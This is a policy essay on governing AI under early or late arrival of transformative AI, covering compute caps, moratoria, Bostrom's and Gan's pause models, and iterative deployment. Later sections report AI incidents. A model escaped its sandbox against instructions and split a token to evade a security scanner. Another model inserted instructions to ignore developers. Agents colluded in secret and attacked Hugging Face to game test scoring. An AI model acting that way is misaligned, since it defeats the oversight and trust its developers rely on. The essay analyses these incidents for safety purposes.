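Until 2028 the falling cap would affect only large companies and perhaps a few governments. By 2035 it would affect a university department with one second-hand chip. In 2044 a hospital training a model to read scans could break the law within a morning. Legislators could exempt such narrow systems, but inspectors would then have to examine the work to see whether the exemption applied. If the cap started at 10^24, as in Scher and colleagues' treaty, it would reach each of these stages about six years sooner.

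Enforcement would spread in the same way. Aguirre would require any linked cluster capable of 10^18 operations a second, about 1,000 H100s, to get regular permission from a remote controller. If chips keep getting 36 per cent faster each year, the long-term rate Heffernan cites, four chips would reach that threshold by the end of 2044. Governments would then be supervising much of ordinary computing to prevent something that had not yet happened, and public support might well run out first.

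### Testing what models can do

A regulator could instead use capability tests to decide which models to cover. Anthropic accepts that this may eventually make more sense, since the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall. The White House has chosen capability tests for its voluntary reviews of frontier models. But officials do not plan to publish the framework, the testing process may be classified, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Secrecy makes it harder for developers to tailor a model to the tests. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests still work, which matters more the longer they remain in use.

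Tests also become obsolete quickly. The FrontierMath problems separated strong models from weak ones in 2025 but no longer do. If each set lasted two years, a regulator would need nine sets by the end of 2044. Over the same period, a staff of 200 specialists would cost $1.8 billion at $100 million a year, excluding inflation and the cost of running the models. A large country could afford that, but legislators would have to keep funding it through years in which nothing alarming happened.

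Compute limits do have two advantages over tests. The first is that people can argue about a benchmark, but a developer either used 10^26 FLOP or did not, as the forum post *Beyond the Threshold* points out. The second is that a compute limit can stop a training run before anyone discovers the model's dangerous abilities, whereas a test can find only the dangers its designers thought to look for. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) warns that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities not seen in existing ones.

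In November 2026 OpenAI proposed perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after its initial training, as a measure somewhere between the two. It would capture better algorithms as well as more compute, but scores depend on how each company divides text into tokens, and they leave out later training. A perplexity limit would have missed most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own figures show little difference between the two models, although the newer one was far more capable.

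### Rules based on company size

Rules based on company size weaken much more slowly than rules based on FLOP. California's strictest duties apply to frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). With annual inflation of 2.5 per cent, that threshold would be worth about $320 million in today's money by the end of 2044. Over the same period, threefold yearly improvement would weaken a compute threshold by a factor of 387 million.

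However, the California law and Anthropic's proposal cover a company only if it meets both a compute threshold and a size threshold. At the threefold rate, the compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall below Anthropic's 10^25 threshold in early 2029, and even an enormous company could then build it without being covered. Congress could avoid this by using only a size threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, comes close to doing so. Its full licensing scheme applies only to companies with very high revenue and AI spending, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*.

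Training compute is a good guide to a model's danger as long as dangerous models are expensive to train. It could become a very poor guide in the 2040s if a new method let a small team train a dangerous model for $76,000. By then, large companies would have paid for 18 years of audits, many of them of products that posed little risk.

Regulators could also control how companies divide their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts the share it uses for capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent. A percentage doesn't go out of date as quickly as a fixed number, but 20 per cent of a much larger and more efficient fleet of chips could still produce faster progress than 66 per cent of today's does. The rule would also need detailed logs and trusted auditors for as long as it lasted.

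### Review dates and expiry clauses

Someone defending a cap could reply that it was only meant to cover a short dangerous period while governments worked out something better. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, offers a related defence of thresholds, which is that a speed limit of 65 miles per hour is arbitrary too, and governments still need to choose a number. Both defences work well for 2028 but poorly for 2044. If today's best models take 10^27 FLOP, matching them at the end of 2028 would take 1.1 × 10^26 at the threefold rate, still just above the state laws' threshold. But while a car at 65 miles per hour is about as dangerous every year, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is not. LawAI accepts that thresholds need updating.

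If a cap is meant to last only a short time, the law should include an end date. Aguirre's cap stays until governments agree to lift it, and *A Narrow Path* has a 20-year aim, so neither can be defended as a short-term measure. A three-year term would cover an arrival at the end of 2028. Legislators could then renew the cap only if they had evidence that it still blocked dangerous training, and they would set a new limit based on the algorithms in use at that time.

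Thresholds need more frequent reviews. With threefold improvement each year, a threshold weakens by a factor of 3 between annual reviews, but by a factor of 243 between reviews five years apart. California's law requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from January 2027, though the legislature must still pass them. The European Commission must amend the 10^25 threshold "when necessary" to reflect better algorithms and hardware, but it has no deadline, and the threshold had not changed two years after the Act became law.

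Legislators also need to state what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to cover only the few most advanced models has to rise as companies use more compute, while one meant to cover models capable of a particular harm has to fall as algorithms improve. If the law doesn't state the purpose, reviewers could move the threshold in either direction, and companies would lobby them to raise it.

Putting an expiry date on a compute cap creates a risk, because developers who know the date can buy chips in advance and plan a huge training run for when the cap ends. Raising the cap in steps, with time to test models after each one, would be safer than letting it lapse all at once.

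## A moratorium begun decades before transformative AI

A moratorium is a binding halt on developing AI beyond a stated level by any route, including better algorithms, whereas a compute cap still lets companies develop AI below the compute limit. Supporters and critics both use "pause" for anything from two weeks to several decades. If transformative AI is due at the end of 2028, every version of a pause has to start within two years, so the differences between them can look small. If it is due at the end of 2044, the starting dates could be 17 years apart.

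### What people mean by a pause

An immediate halt would begin as soon as governments could agree on one. The most detailed draft treaty for such a halt is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. They think the halt might have to last for decades.

A triggered halt would begin only when someone measures a danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes the closest proposal to this, the AI Futures Project's risk ceiling. Outside assessors would estimate each frontier company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and a company whose risk exceeded a limit such as 1 per cent a month would have to slow down.

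A late pause would come just before the most dangerous step. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it at full scale.

| Proposal | Start if AI is due at the end of 2028 | Start if AI is due at the end of 2044 | Length |
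|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate halt | As soon as possible | As soon as possible | Potentially decades |
| Triggered halt | Probably 2027 or 2028 | Perhaps the early 2040s, or sooner after a false alarm | Until the measured risk falls |
| Late pause | About the end of 2028 | About the end of 2044 | Months to a few years |

The monthly risk ceiling would have to change if transformative AI arrived late. A company that ran a 1 per cent risk every month would have a 21 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within 2 years and an 89 per cent chance within 18 years. To keep the 18-year total at 21 per cent, the ceiling would have to be about a ninth as high. Gan suggests a budget for total risk instead, which would avoid this problem.

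### Why MIRI wants decades

Scher and colleagues think that alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, is probably hard, and that nobody can yet be confident of a solution. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but it might not be enough, and leaders could always end a long halt early. Even if alignment turned out to be easy, leaders would also need years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and extreme concentrations of power.

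The case against delaying a moratorium is that no reliable method predicts when a model will become dangerous. A government that waits for a warning sign may see it only after a company has trained the model, and inspectors would then have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it. Meanwhile, chips would spread to more places, and states might build secret facilities that probably don't exist today.

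Some researchers hope that a short pause would be enough because AI could do the alignment research itself. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble. Early AGI might not be able to solve the problem quickly, and a more capable system that could solve it might not be safe to use.

The draft leaves the conditions for lifting the halt open to debate, but it suggests several:

- an alignment field that has been solving problems successfully for years
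- an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a cautious AI project under global monitoring

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), MIRI's earlier research agenda, allows for a halt of "years, decades, or centuries". It says the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for solving the known safety problems.

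These conditions are hard to meet during a halt. Alignment researchers need a record of success, but the most worrying problems may appear only in models that the treaty forbids, so success on weaker models might not show whether their methods would work on stronger ones. Barnett and Scher suggest a partial solution, an exception for one secure international project that develops advanced AI slowly. The halt might then last until governments trusted each other enough to run that project together.

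### When AI would have arrived anyway

A moratorium that works delays transformative AI. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2044 only because a treaty will delay it until then can't use that date as an argument against the treaty. To judge a moratorium, a government has to estimate when AI would arrive without one.

Suppose governments halt all AI progress from the end of 2026 to the end of 2044. This delays transformative AI by 18 years, from 2028 to 2046 if it was 2 years away when the halt began, or from 2044 to 2062 if it was 18 years away. The halt is much more useful in the first case, because it prevents an emergency and gives safety researchers time they would not have had. In the second case, governments could have prevented the same danger by starting the halt in 2043, provided they could still enforce one, and researchers would have spent the intervening years studying systems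 much closer to the dangerous ones.

If 2035 were uneventful, people living under the halt could not easily tell whether the treaty had prevented a disaster or transformative AI had been far away all along. Progress at the frontier is the best evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, and an immediate halt would stop that progress.

### The costs over 18 years

Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 1.1 billion over 18 years, and he hopes superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. But a halt causes only the deaths that AI would have prevented after it arrived. If transformative AI would have arrived at the end of 2028, the upper limit by the end of 2044 is about 1 billion deaths, and the real figure would be much lower because new medicines need long trials. If it would have arrived at the end of 2044, it would have saved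 nobody before then.

People would still lose the benefits of better sub-transformative AI in the meantime. The treaty reduces this loss by leaving today's models in use and making exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But businesses in 2044 would be running roughly the general models of 2026. Anyone who wanted more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

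Enforcement would also extend further into research than it does under most arms treaties. A fixed limit on FLOP allows more capable models as algorithms improve, so Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it. Governments would interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. If another approach to AI looked promising, the ban might expand to cover it.

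Researchers might accept these rules for 2 years as an emergency measure. Over 18 years, universities would train a new generation of mathematicians and programmers with the relevant skills, so there would be more people to watch. One published idea could also do lasting damage. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. But Barnett and Scher write that illegal research may slow if new ideas become harder to find and the people looking for them have few resources.

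A country could also leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues would let existing chips stay in use, which makes the treaty easier to join but quicker to break. If governments dismantled the chip supply chain instead, a country that left might need a decade or more to rebuild it. An 18-year halt would also have to survive several changes of government. Barnett and Scher want a halt that survives them better than the Iran nuclear deal did. The United States agreed to that deal in 2015 and left it in 2018, after one change of president.

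Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. A pause could also become permanent, because leaders might prefer to wait a little longer each time the end date approached, and their successors would have their own reasons to delay.

### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is computing power that builds up during a halt and allows a sudden jump in capability when the halt ends. If the compute that a dollar buys keeps growing by 49 per cent a year, as it has recently, a fixed budget will buy 2.2 times as much at the end of 2028 and about 1,300 times as much at the end of 2044. If a halt ended then, a company could skip every intermediate model and train one with 1,300 times as much compute as today's for the same price. Secret improvements to algorithms would make the jump larger.

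The real overhang would probably be smaller, because chip progress is funded largely by sales to AI companies, which a halt would reduce. Raising the limit in steps would also help. If governments raised it tenfold at a time, with six months of testing after each step, they could use up a 1,300-fold overhang in about a year and a half. But this works only if the treaty ends in an orderly way, because a collapse would give every country a reason to use the whole overhang at once.

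### Bostrom's model of the best delay

Bostrom tries to calculate how long a delay is worth having, counting only the interests of people alive today. He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it. If the launch goes well, he assumes ageing stops and everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

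He then lets people wait while safety improves. Waiting costs each person about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, but it lowers the chance that the launch kills everyone. Let *p* be the risk of launching today, *m*₀ the yearly death rate now (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If safety work removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year, the risk falls at a continuous rate of *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). The delay that gives the longest life expectancy is

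*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the number inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The table shows some results.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 5% | Falls 10% | Falls 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch at once | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
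| 95% | 31 years | 21 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years |

If safety progress is very slow, waiting isn't worthwhile unless the danger is extreme, and if progress is very fast, a long wait is unnecessary. In this model, an 18-year delay is never the best choice unless the initial risk is at least 76 per cent, whatever the rate of progress. This result supports MIRI's position more than it may seem to, because MIRI's researchers think extinction is the likely result of building superintelligence soon. They could accept all of Bostrom's arithmetic and still want a delay of decades.

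The formula assumes that someone could launch AGI today. If the technology itself takes until the end of 2044, there will be 18 years for safety research even without a moratorium. If that research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, a risk of 50 per cent would fall to 7.5 per cent by then, and the best choice under the model would be to launch AGI as soon as it was ready. This result depends heavily on whether early research still applies to the systems of 2044.

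Bostrom's fuller model separates the years before AGI exists from any pause afterwards. He expects safety work to speed up sharply for a few weeks or months once researchers have the actual system to study, stay fairly fast for about a year, and then slow down. In most of his scenarios, the best pause starts when AGI becomes available and lasts from a few months to a few years. In many of them, he would also speed up development before AGI so that this faster safety work starts sooner.

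If ordinary medicine greatly slowed ageing before 2044, fewer people would die while waiting for advanced AI, which would favour longer waits. Such medical progress is more likely to come first if AI arrives late. Bostrom gives the example of a 90 per cent fall in age-related decline within five years. A 50-year wait would then lead to no more deaths than a wait of less than 10 years does now.

### The objections to Bostrom

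In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, although much of Bostrom's earlier work stressed the importance of future generations. He also objects that Bostrom's paper measures people's well-being and largely ignores their preferences. He thinks few people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He notes that the paper says nothing about consent, and he would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence.

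Commenters on the paper raised similar objections and some new ones. Some argued that a calculation for existing people should include their wishes for their children to outlive them and for humanity to continue. Others thought the paper neglected outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude, and gave too little weight to ways of extending life without superintelligence. One commenter assumed that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for future generations, and found the model's results very sensitive to that change.

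Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this standpoint as the whole of ethics and wanted to work out one part of a more complicated view. He added that governments give far more weight to current citizens than to people who might exist in the distant future. The paper says it doesn't imply any particular policy.

The objection about future generations is the most serious. In the model, extinction means the loss of about 8 billion lives and nothing more, so a launch can be optimal even if it will probably kill everyone. Bostrom acknowledges that even very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who counts future people, as he argued in 2003. The objection about consent also applies to a long halt, since many old and sick people would die during it without having agreed to wait.

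In the formula above, with a 50 per cent risk and 10 per cent yearly progress, raising life expectancy from 1,400 years to a million shortens the best delay only from 9.4 years to 9.1. This contradicts another complaint, that the 1,400-year figure is arbitrary and that a million years would make immediate launch best in almost every case.

### Can a pause make things worse?

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a much shorter period, the 18 months it would take at full speed to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at nearly everything. The danger comes from state hazard, the monthly risk of having a model of a given ability in use, and step hazard, the risk of each advance to a stronger model. A pause stops the step hazard, but the state hazard continues because the existing model stays in use.

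Gan first assumes that, after a pause, a company resumes the same path it would have followed without one. The benefit of a month's pause is then *mA* − *w*, where *m* is the safety knowledge gained, *A* is the total hazard still ahead and *w* is the hazard from waiting that month. His example uses a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, which makes *A* about 1.386. With *m* at 0.086 and *w* at 0.00235, the first month of a pause lowers the total hazard by about 0.117. If research yields no safety knowledge, *m* is zero and each month of waiting adds *w* to the hazard.

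Growing compute can reverse that result. If compute doubles every six months, a company that pauses for a year resumes with four times as much, so it spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels. In Gan's example, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the hazard during the pause and removes 0.201 afterwards. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 per cent, even though nobody learns anything during the pause. A pause that starts after month 12.8 still raises the risk, because the model in use by then is too dangerous to keep using while the company waits.

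This seems to contradict the usual worry about compute overhang, but it depends on the assumption that an advance is equally risky at any speed. If fast advances are more dangerous, as Gan acknowledges, catching up after a pause could add risk. His figures combine the AI Futures Project's judgments with his own illustrative choices, since nobody has measured these hazards. How the company uses the pause matters far more. If it moves its capability-research compute to safety work for those 12 months and then follows its original path, the chance of catastrophe falls to 15 per cent.

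The model was built for timescales of months, but its starting hazard allows a rough estimate over decades. If governments let a company reach the start of this period and then kept its AI system in use for 18 years without learning anything, the wait alone would carry about a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe. This supports MIRI's view that a long halt should begin before anyone trains such a system.

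### Halts in other fields

Governments have kept some moratoria going for decades, though none covered a technology as valuable as advanced AI might be.

| Halt | Dates | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests by the US, UK and Soviet Union | November 1958 to September 1961 | The Soviet Union resumed testing after almost three years |
| US nuclear explosive tests | From September 1992 | Lasted more than 30 years without a global treaty in force |
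| Commercial whaling | From the 1985–86 season | Lasted about 40 years, with Norway, Iceland and Japan hunting outside it |
| US funding of some gain-of-function research | October 2014 to December 2017 | Officials replaced it with case-by-case review |

The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing is the most worrying precedent. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union secretly prepared to resume testing, then carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. An AI moratorium could end the same way if a country stockpiled chips and research before leaving.

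The later American halt lasted much longer because the United States had less to gain from testing. It had already carried out more than 1,000 tests and could check its weapons with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. Other countries could also detect a large underground explosion from far away. A halt on AI, by contrast, would begin while people still expected enormous gains from the forbidden work.

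Whaling shows how a temporary measure can become permanent. The International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982 and planned to review it by 1990, but commercial catch limits remain at zero. Japan hunted under an exemption for scientific research and left the commission in 2019. The ban still protected most large whales, partly because vegetable oil and petroleum had already replaced most whale products.

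Gain-of-function research includes experiments that make a virus more infectious or deadlier. The 2014 pause covered only federal money for certain work on influenza, SARS and MERS, so privately funded and foreign laboratories could continue. President Trump ordered a new pause on dangerous gain-of-function funding in May 2025. Two pauses in 11 years suggest that a government can pause research, let it resume and pause it again as its view of the danger changes, at least when it controls the funding.

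### The company pauses of 2026

AI companies have paused some training, but for much shorter periods. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by trial and reward, until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

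OpenAI paused training again in September after an agent got past an internet filter. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that the company paused all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that involved tools, without setting an end date.

These triggered halts show that a company will stop after a serious incident. But the incidents had already happened, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Two weeks is about 2 per cent of a 2-year wait and 0.2 per cent of an 18-year one.

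Longer pauses are difficult for a company acting alone. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Bostrom thinks one of the less risky kinds of pause is for the leading developer to use its lead for safety work, because the pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. He notes that any such lead is currently only a few months.

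In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and governments to slow AI development together. He hoped to gain an extra year or two for alignment, testing and research into how models work internally. If transformative AI would otherwise arrive at the end of 2028, that would at most double the remaining time. If it would otherwise arrive at the end of 2044, a pause in 2027 would add little to the 18 years already available. The same year or two would be much more useful in 2043, when researchers could study systems close to the dangerous ones.

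### Keeping the ability to stop

A government can prepare for a halt without starting one. Barnett and Scher propose building the necessary laws, institutions and technology, which they call an "Off Switch", before any moratorium. They argue that even people who doubt the alignment problem should want it, since it would also help against terrorism and other threats. For a government that thinks 2044 is possible, building the switch is a much better choice than an immediate halt, because it sacrifices far less while AI is still harmless and can be ready by 2028 if the early forecasts are right.

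Governments' ability to halt AI development will not last unless they maintain it. Once ordinary computers can train dangerous AI, a halt might be impossible to enforce. Governments should therefore agree to halt development if there is evidence either that AI is becoming dangerous or that they will soon lose the ability to stop it. The second kind of evidence could come years earlier, while the models themselves still look safe.

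## Releasing AI step by step and learning from each release

A government that decides against an early halt still has to learn about AI while companies keep improving it. OpenAI has long favoured iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually stronger systems so that developers and society can learn from each. A late arrival should suit this strategy because it leaves time for more rounds of learning.

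### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* set out the strategy in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out. OpenAI wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so it was very hard to plan without trying systems in the real world. It wanted to release weaker systems while the stakes were low so that it would have more than one chance to get AGI right.

In each round, a company releases a system and people use it in ways nobody had tested. Some of those uses go badly. The company fixes the system and improves its tests, while lawmakers, schools and employers adapt their rules. The next round starts when the company releases a stronger system.

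OpenAI said it would change its plans if the harms of release, including a faster and less safe race, came to outweigh the benefits. By 2025 it sounded more confident. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* described AGI as one point in a continuous series of systems, so the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that this made the company favour releasing models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

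The latest version relies less on public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI said in an essay for ChatGPT's fourth anniversary later that month that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

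### How many rounds there would be

Suppose a company makes a major release every six months and a legislature revises its AI law every four years. Both figures are assumptions, though the EU AI Act took about three years to get from proposal to adoption.

| | End of 2028 | End of 2035 | End of 2044 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major releases | 4 | 18 | 36 |
| Full revisions of the law | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Share of the remaining progress in each release | 25% | 5.6% | 2.8% |

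A late arrival would help the slower, institutional cycle most. By the end of 2028, developers would have had four chances to find and fix mistakes, but lawmakers would not have completed a single revision. By the end of 2044, lawmakers could have passed a rule, seen how companies got around it, and rewritten it four times. Courts and insurers also need years of cases before they know which precautions work.

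The last row is based on the assumption that progress comes in equal steps. If it does, the final system before transformative AI would be much closer to it in the 2044 case, so lessons from that system would be more likely to apply. But in 2023 OpenAI expected the last stages to go quickly even if the transition began slowly. If they did, several years of small steps could end in a few very large ones.

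How much people can learn from releases also depends on why advanced AI is delayed. If a treaty is holding AI back, there will be no stronger releases to learn from, although lawmakers can still improve their rules for existing systems. If today's methods stall and researchers replace them in 2040, many technical lessons from the first 27 or so releases may be useless.

### Evidence that people learn from failures

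In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI had not tested specifically for this behavior before the release. Users noticed it at once, and within days OpenAI began withdrawing the update. It also promised to test for the problem before future releases.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) documents a more serious failure in a model built to work alone for very long periods. The company found it during limited use by its own staff. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off computer it was working on, then posted the results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In another case, it split a password-like token into two pieces so a security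 scanner would not recognise it.

OpenAI suspended access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions, and it added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause its work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour and missed only cases that OpenAI judged minor. The company then restored limited access. This is its own account of a small test, but it describes a full round of learning, including a problem that the older tests had missed.

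Commercial aviation has a much longer record. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra calculated that the worldwide risk of a passenger being killed fell from about 1 in 350,000 per flight boarded in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a 39-fold improvement. The risk halved about every nine years. At that pace, it would fall by 14 per cent over a 2-year wait and by 75 per cent over an 18-year one.

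Better engines and navigation account for part of that improvement, but airlines also learned to tell each other about their mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same error about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the US government set up a confidential system, run by NASA, for crews to report dangerous incidents that had not led to a crash.

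### Whether the lessons carry over

Learning from each release was easier in aviation, because an aircraft cannot try to hide a fault and investigators could assume that metal and air would behave the same way in the next model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* accepts part of this difference, conceding that it is hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In 2025 the company had already called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive".

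The worst case for iterative deployment is a system that can defeat correction, either by hiding its failures so that developers never start fixing them or by stopping people from switching it off. Today's models already hide failures in crude ways. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that when summarizing its own work, one unreleased model had added instructions to ignore developer messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.

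OpenAI caught that behaviour, and defenders of iterative deployment can fairly say that developers are better off practising on models that hide things badly. But it is hard to know when this practice has stopped working. If reported incidents fell every year until 2044, AI might have become safer, or it might have become better at concealment. Falling crash numbers are not ambiguous in this way. Developers could reduce the ambiguity in AI incident reports by training a model to hide a fault and asking outside investigators to find it, but this tests only the kinds of concealment people have thought of.

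Extra time is therefore worth less for technical lessons than one would expect from 36 releases, because a repair to one model may not work on its successor. Habits of reporting problems, experienced investigators and clear rules about who can stop a system should last longer, but they would not help after a failure so severe that nobody could try again.

### Revenue from releases

A release also brings in money, and developers spend much of it on stronger systems. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) write that OpenAI became a product company to deploy systems and learn from how people used them. They also admit that commercial and national competition is "hard to escape". The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* notes that learning from products also suits the company's commercial strategy.

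Iterative deployment could therefore shorten the time available for learning from releases, which would make it less valuable. If the revenue brought transformative AI forward from the end of 2044 to the end of 2035, developers would lose 18 of their 36 rounds and lawmakers would lose two of their four revisions. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because investors also fund development in the hope of future products.

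According to the Alignment Forum's copy of *Planning for AGI and beyond*, many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff, because an earlier start might make coordination easier and leave less of a compute overhang. That is a reasonable argument about takeoff, but it conflicts with the argument for giving institutions time. OpenAI's newer proposal fits a late arrival better because it makes progress depend on safeguards, so a company that had not finished its repairs would have to wait even if its last product was selling well.

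### The Hugging Face incident

Some serious failures happen before release. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including an internal research model it did not intend to release. It ran many copies as separate agents, which were supposed to have no contact with one another or the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Many had received impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

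OpenAI had already learned from its public products how to prevent much of this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tests ran without the safeguards used on its public systems. When the company later ran a similar test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it had not switched them on for the original tests. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

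Staff also missed a chance to stop the agents earlier. In late May, one team saw them exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the attack to its agents. Its account of the long-running model, published the same day, said that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

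That account was right about the model it described, but the lessons had not reached another part of the same company. A company that learns only from its public products will also miss what its strongest models do before release. It could miss more by the 2040s if developers keep their best systems for their own research, or if a secret state project builds them. OpenAI paused some training after the attack and now requires monitoring of its more capable models during training and tests that involve tools. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one people get.

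### Incident reports

Other developers can learn from a failure only if they hear about it. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. A rival releasing a model every six months could have put out almost two before learning of the October incident. According to Fried and Sabin, OpenAI now promises to report straightforward cases within 6 business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, can take longer.

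The deadlines are voluntary, and OpenAI decides which incidents qualify. California has sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state has yet to prove this and may count incidents differently from OpenAI. But without a common definition and a legal duty to report, nobody in 2044 could tell whether incidents had become rarer since 2026. Reports also need to cover internal tests and near misses, as they do in aviation.

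### Outside access

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. But it also gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work, and METR called the company very forthcoming in answering questions.

METR also admitted that, while drafting and editing its report, it had weighed the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. The US National Transportation Safety Board does not face that problem, because it can investigate air crashes without an airline's permission. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the METR report asked for the same kind of access to AI companies. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging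 Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

In November OpenAI gave four outside groups access to some of its internal models, code and data. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working there for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo's four months are also shorter than one assumed release cycle. To learn across 36 releases, investigators would need permanent access and funding that the company could not withdraw.

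### Authority to withdraw a system

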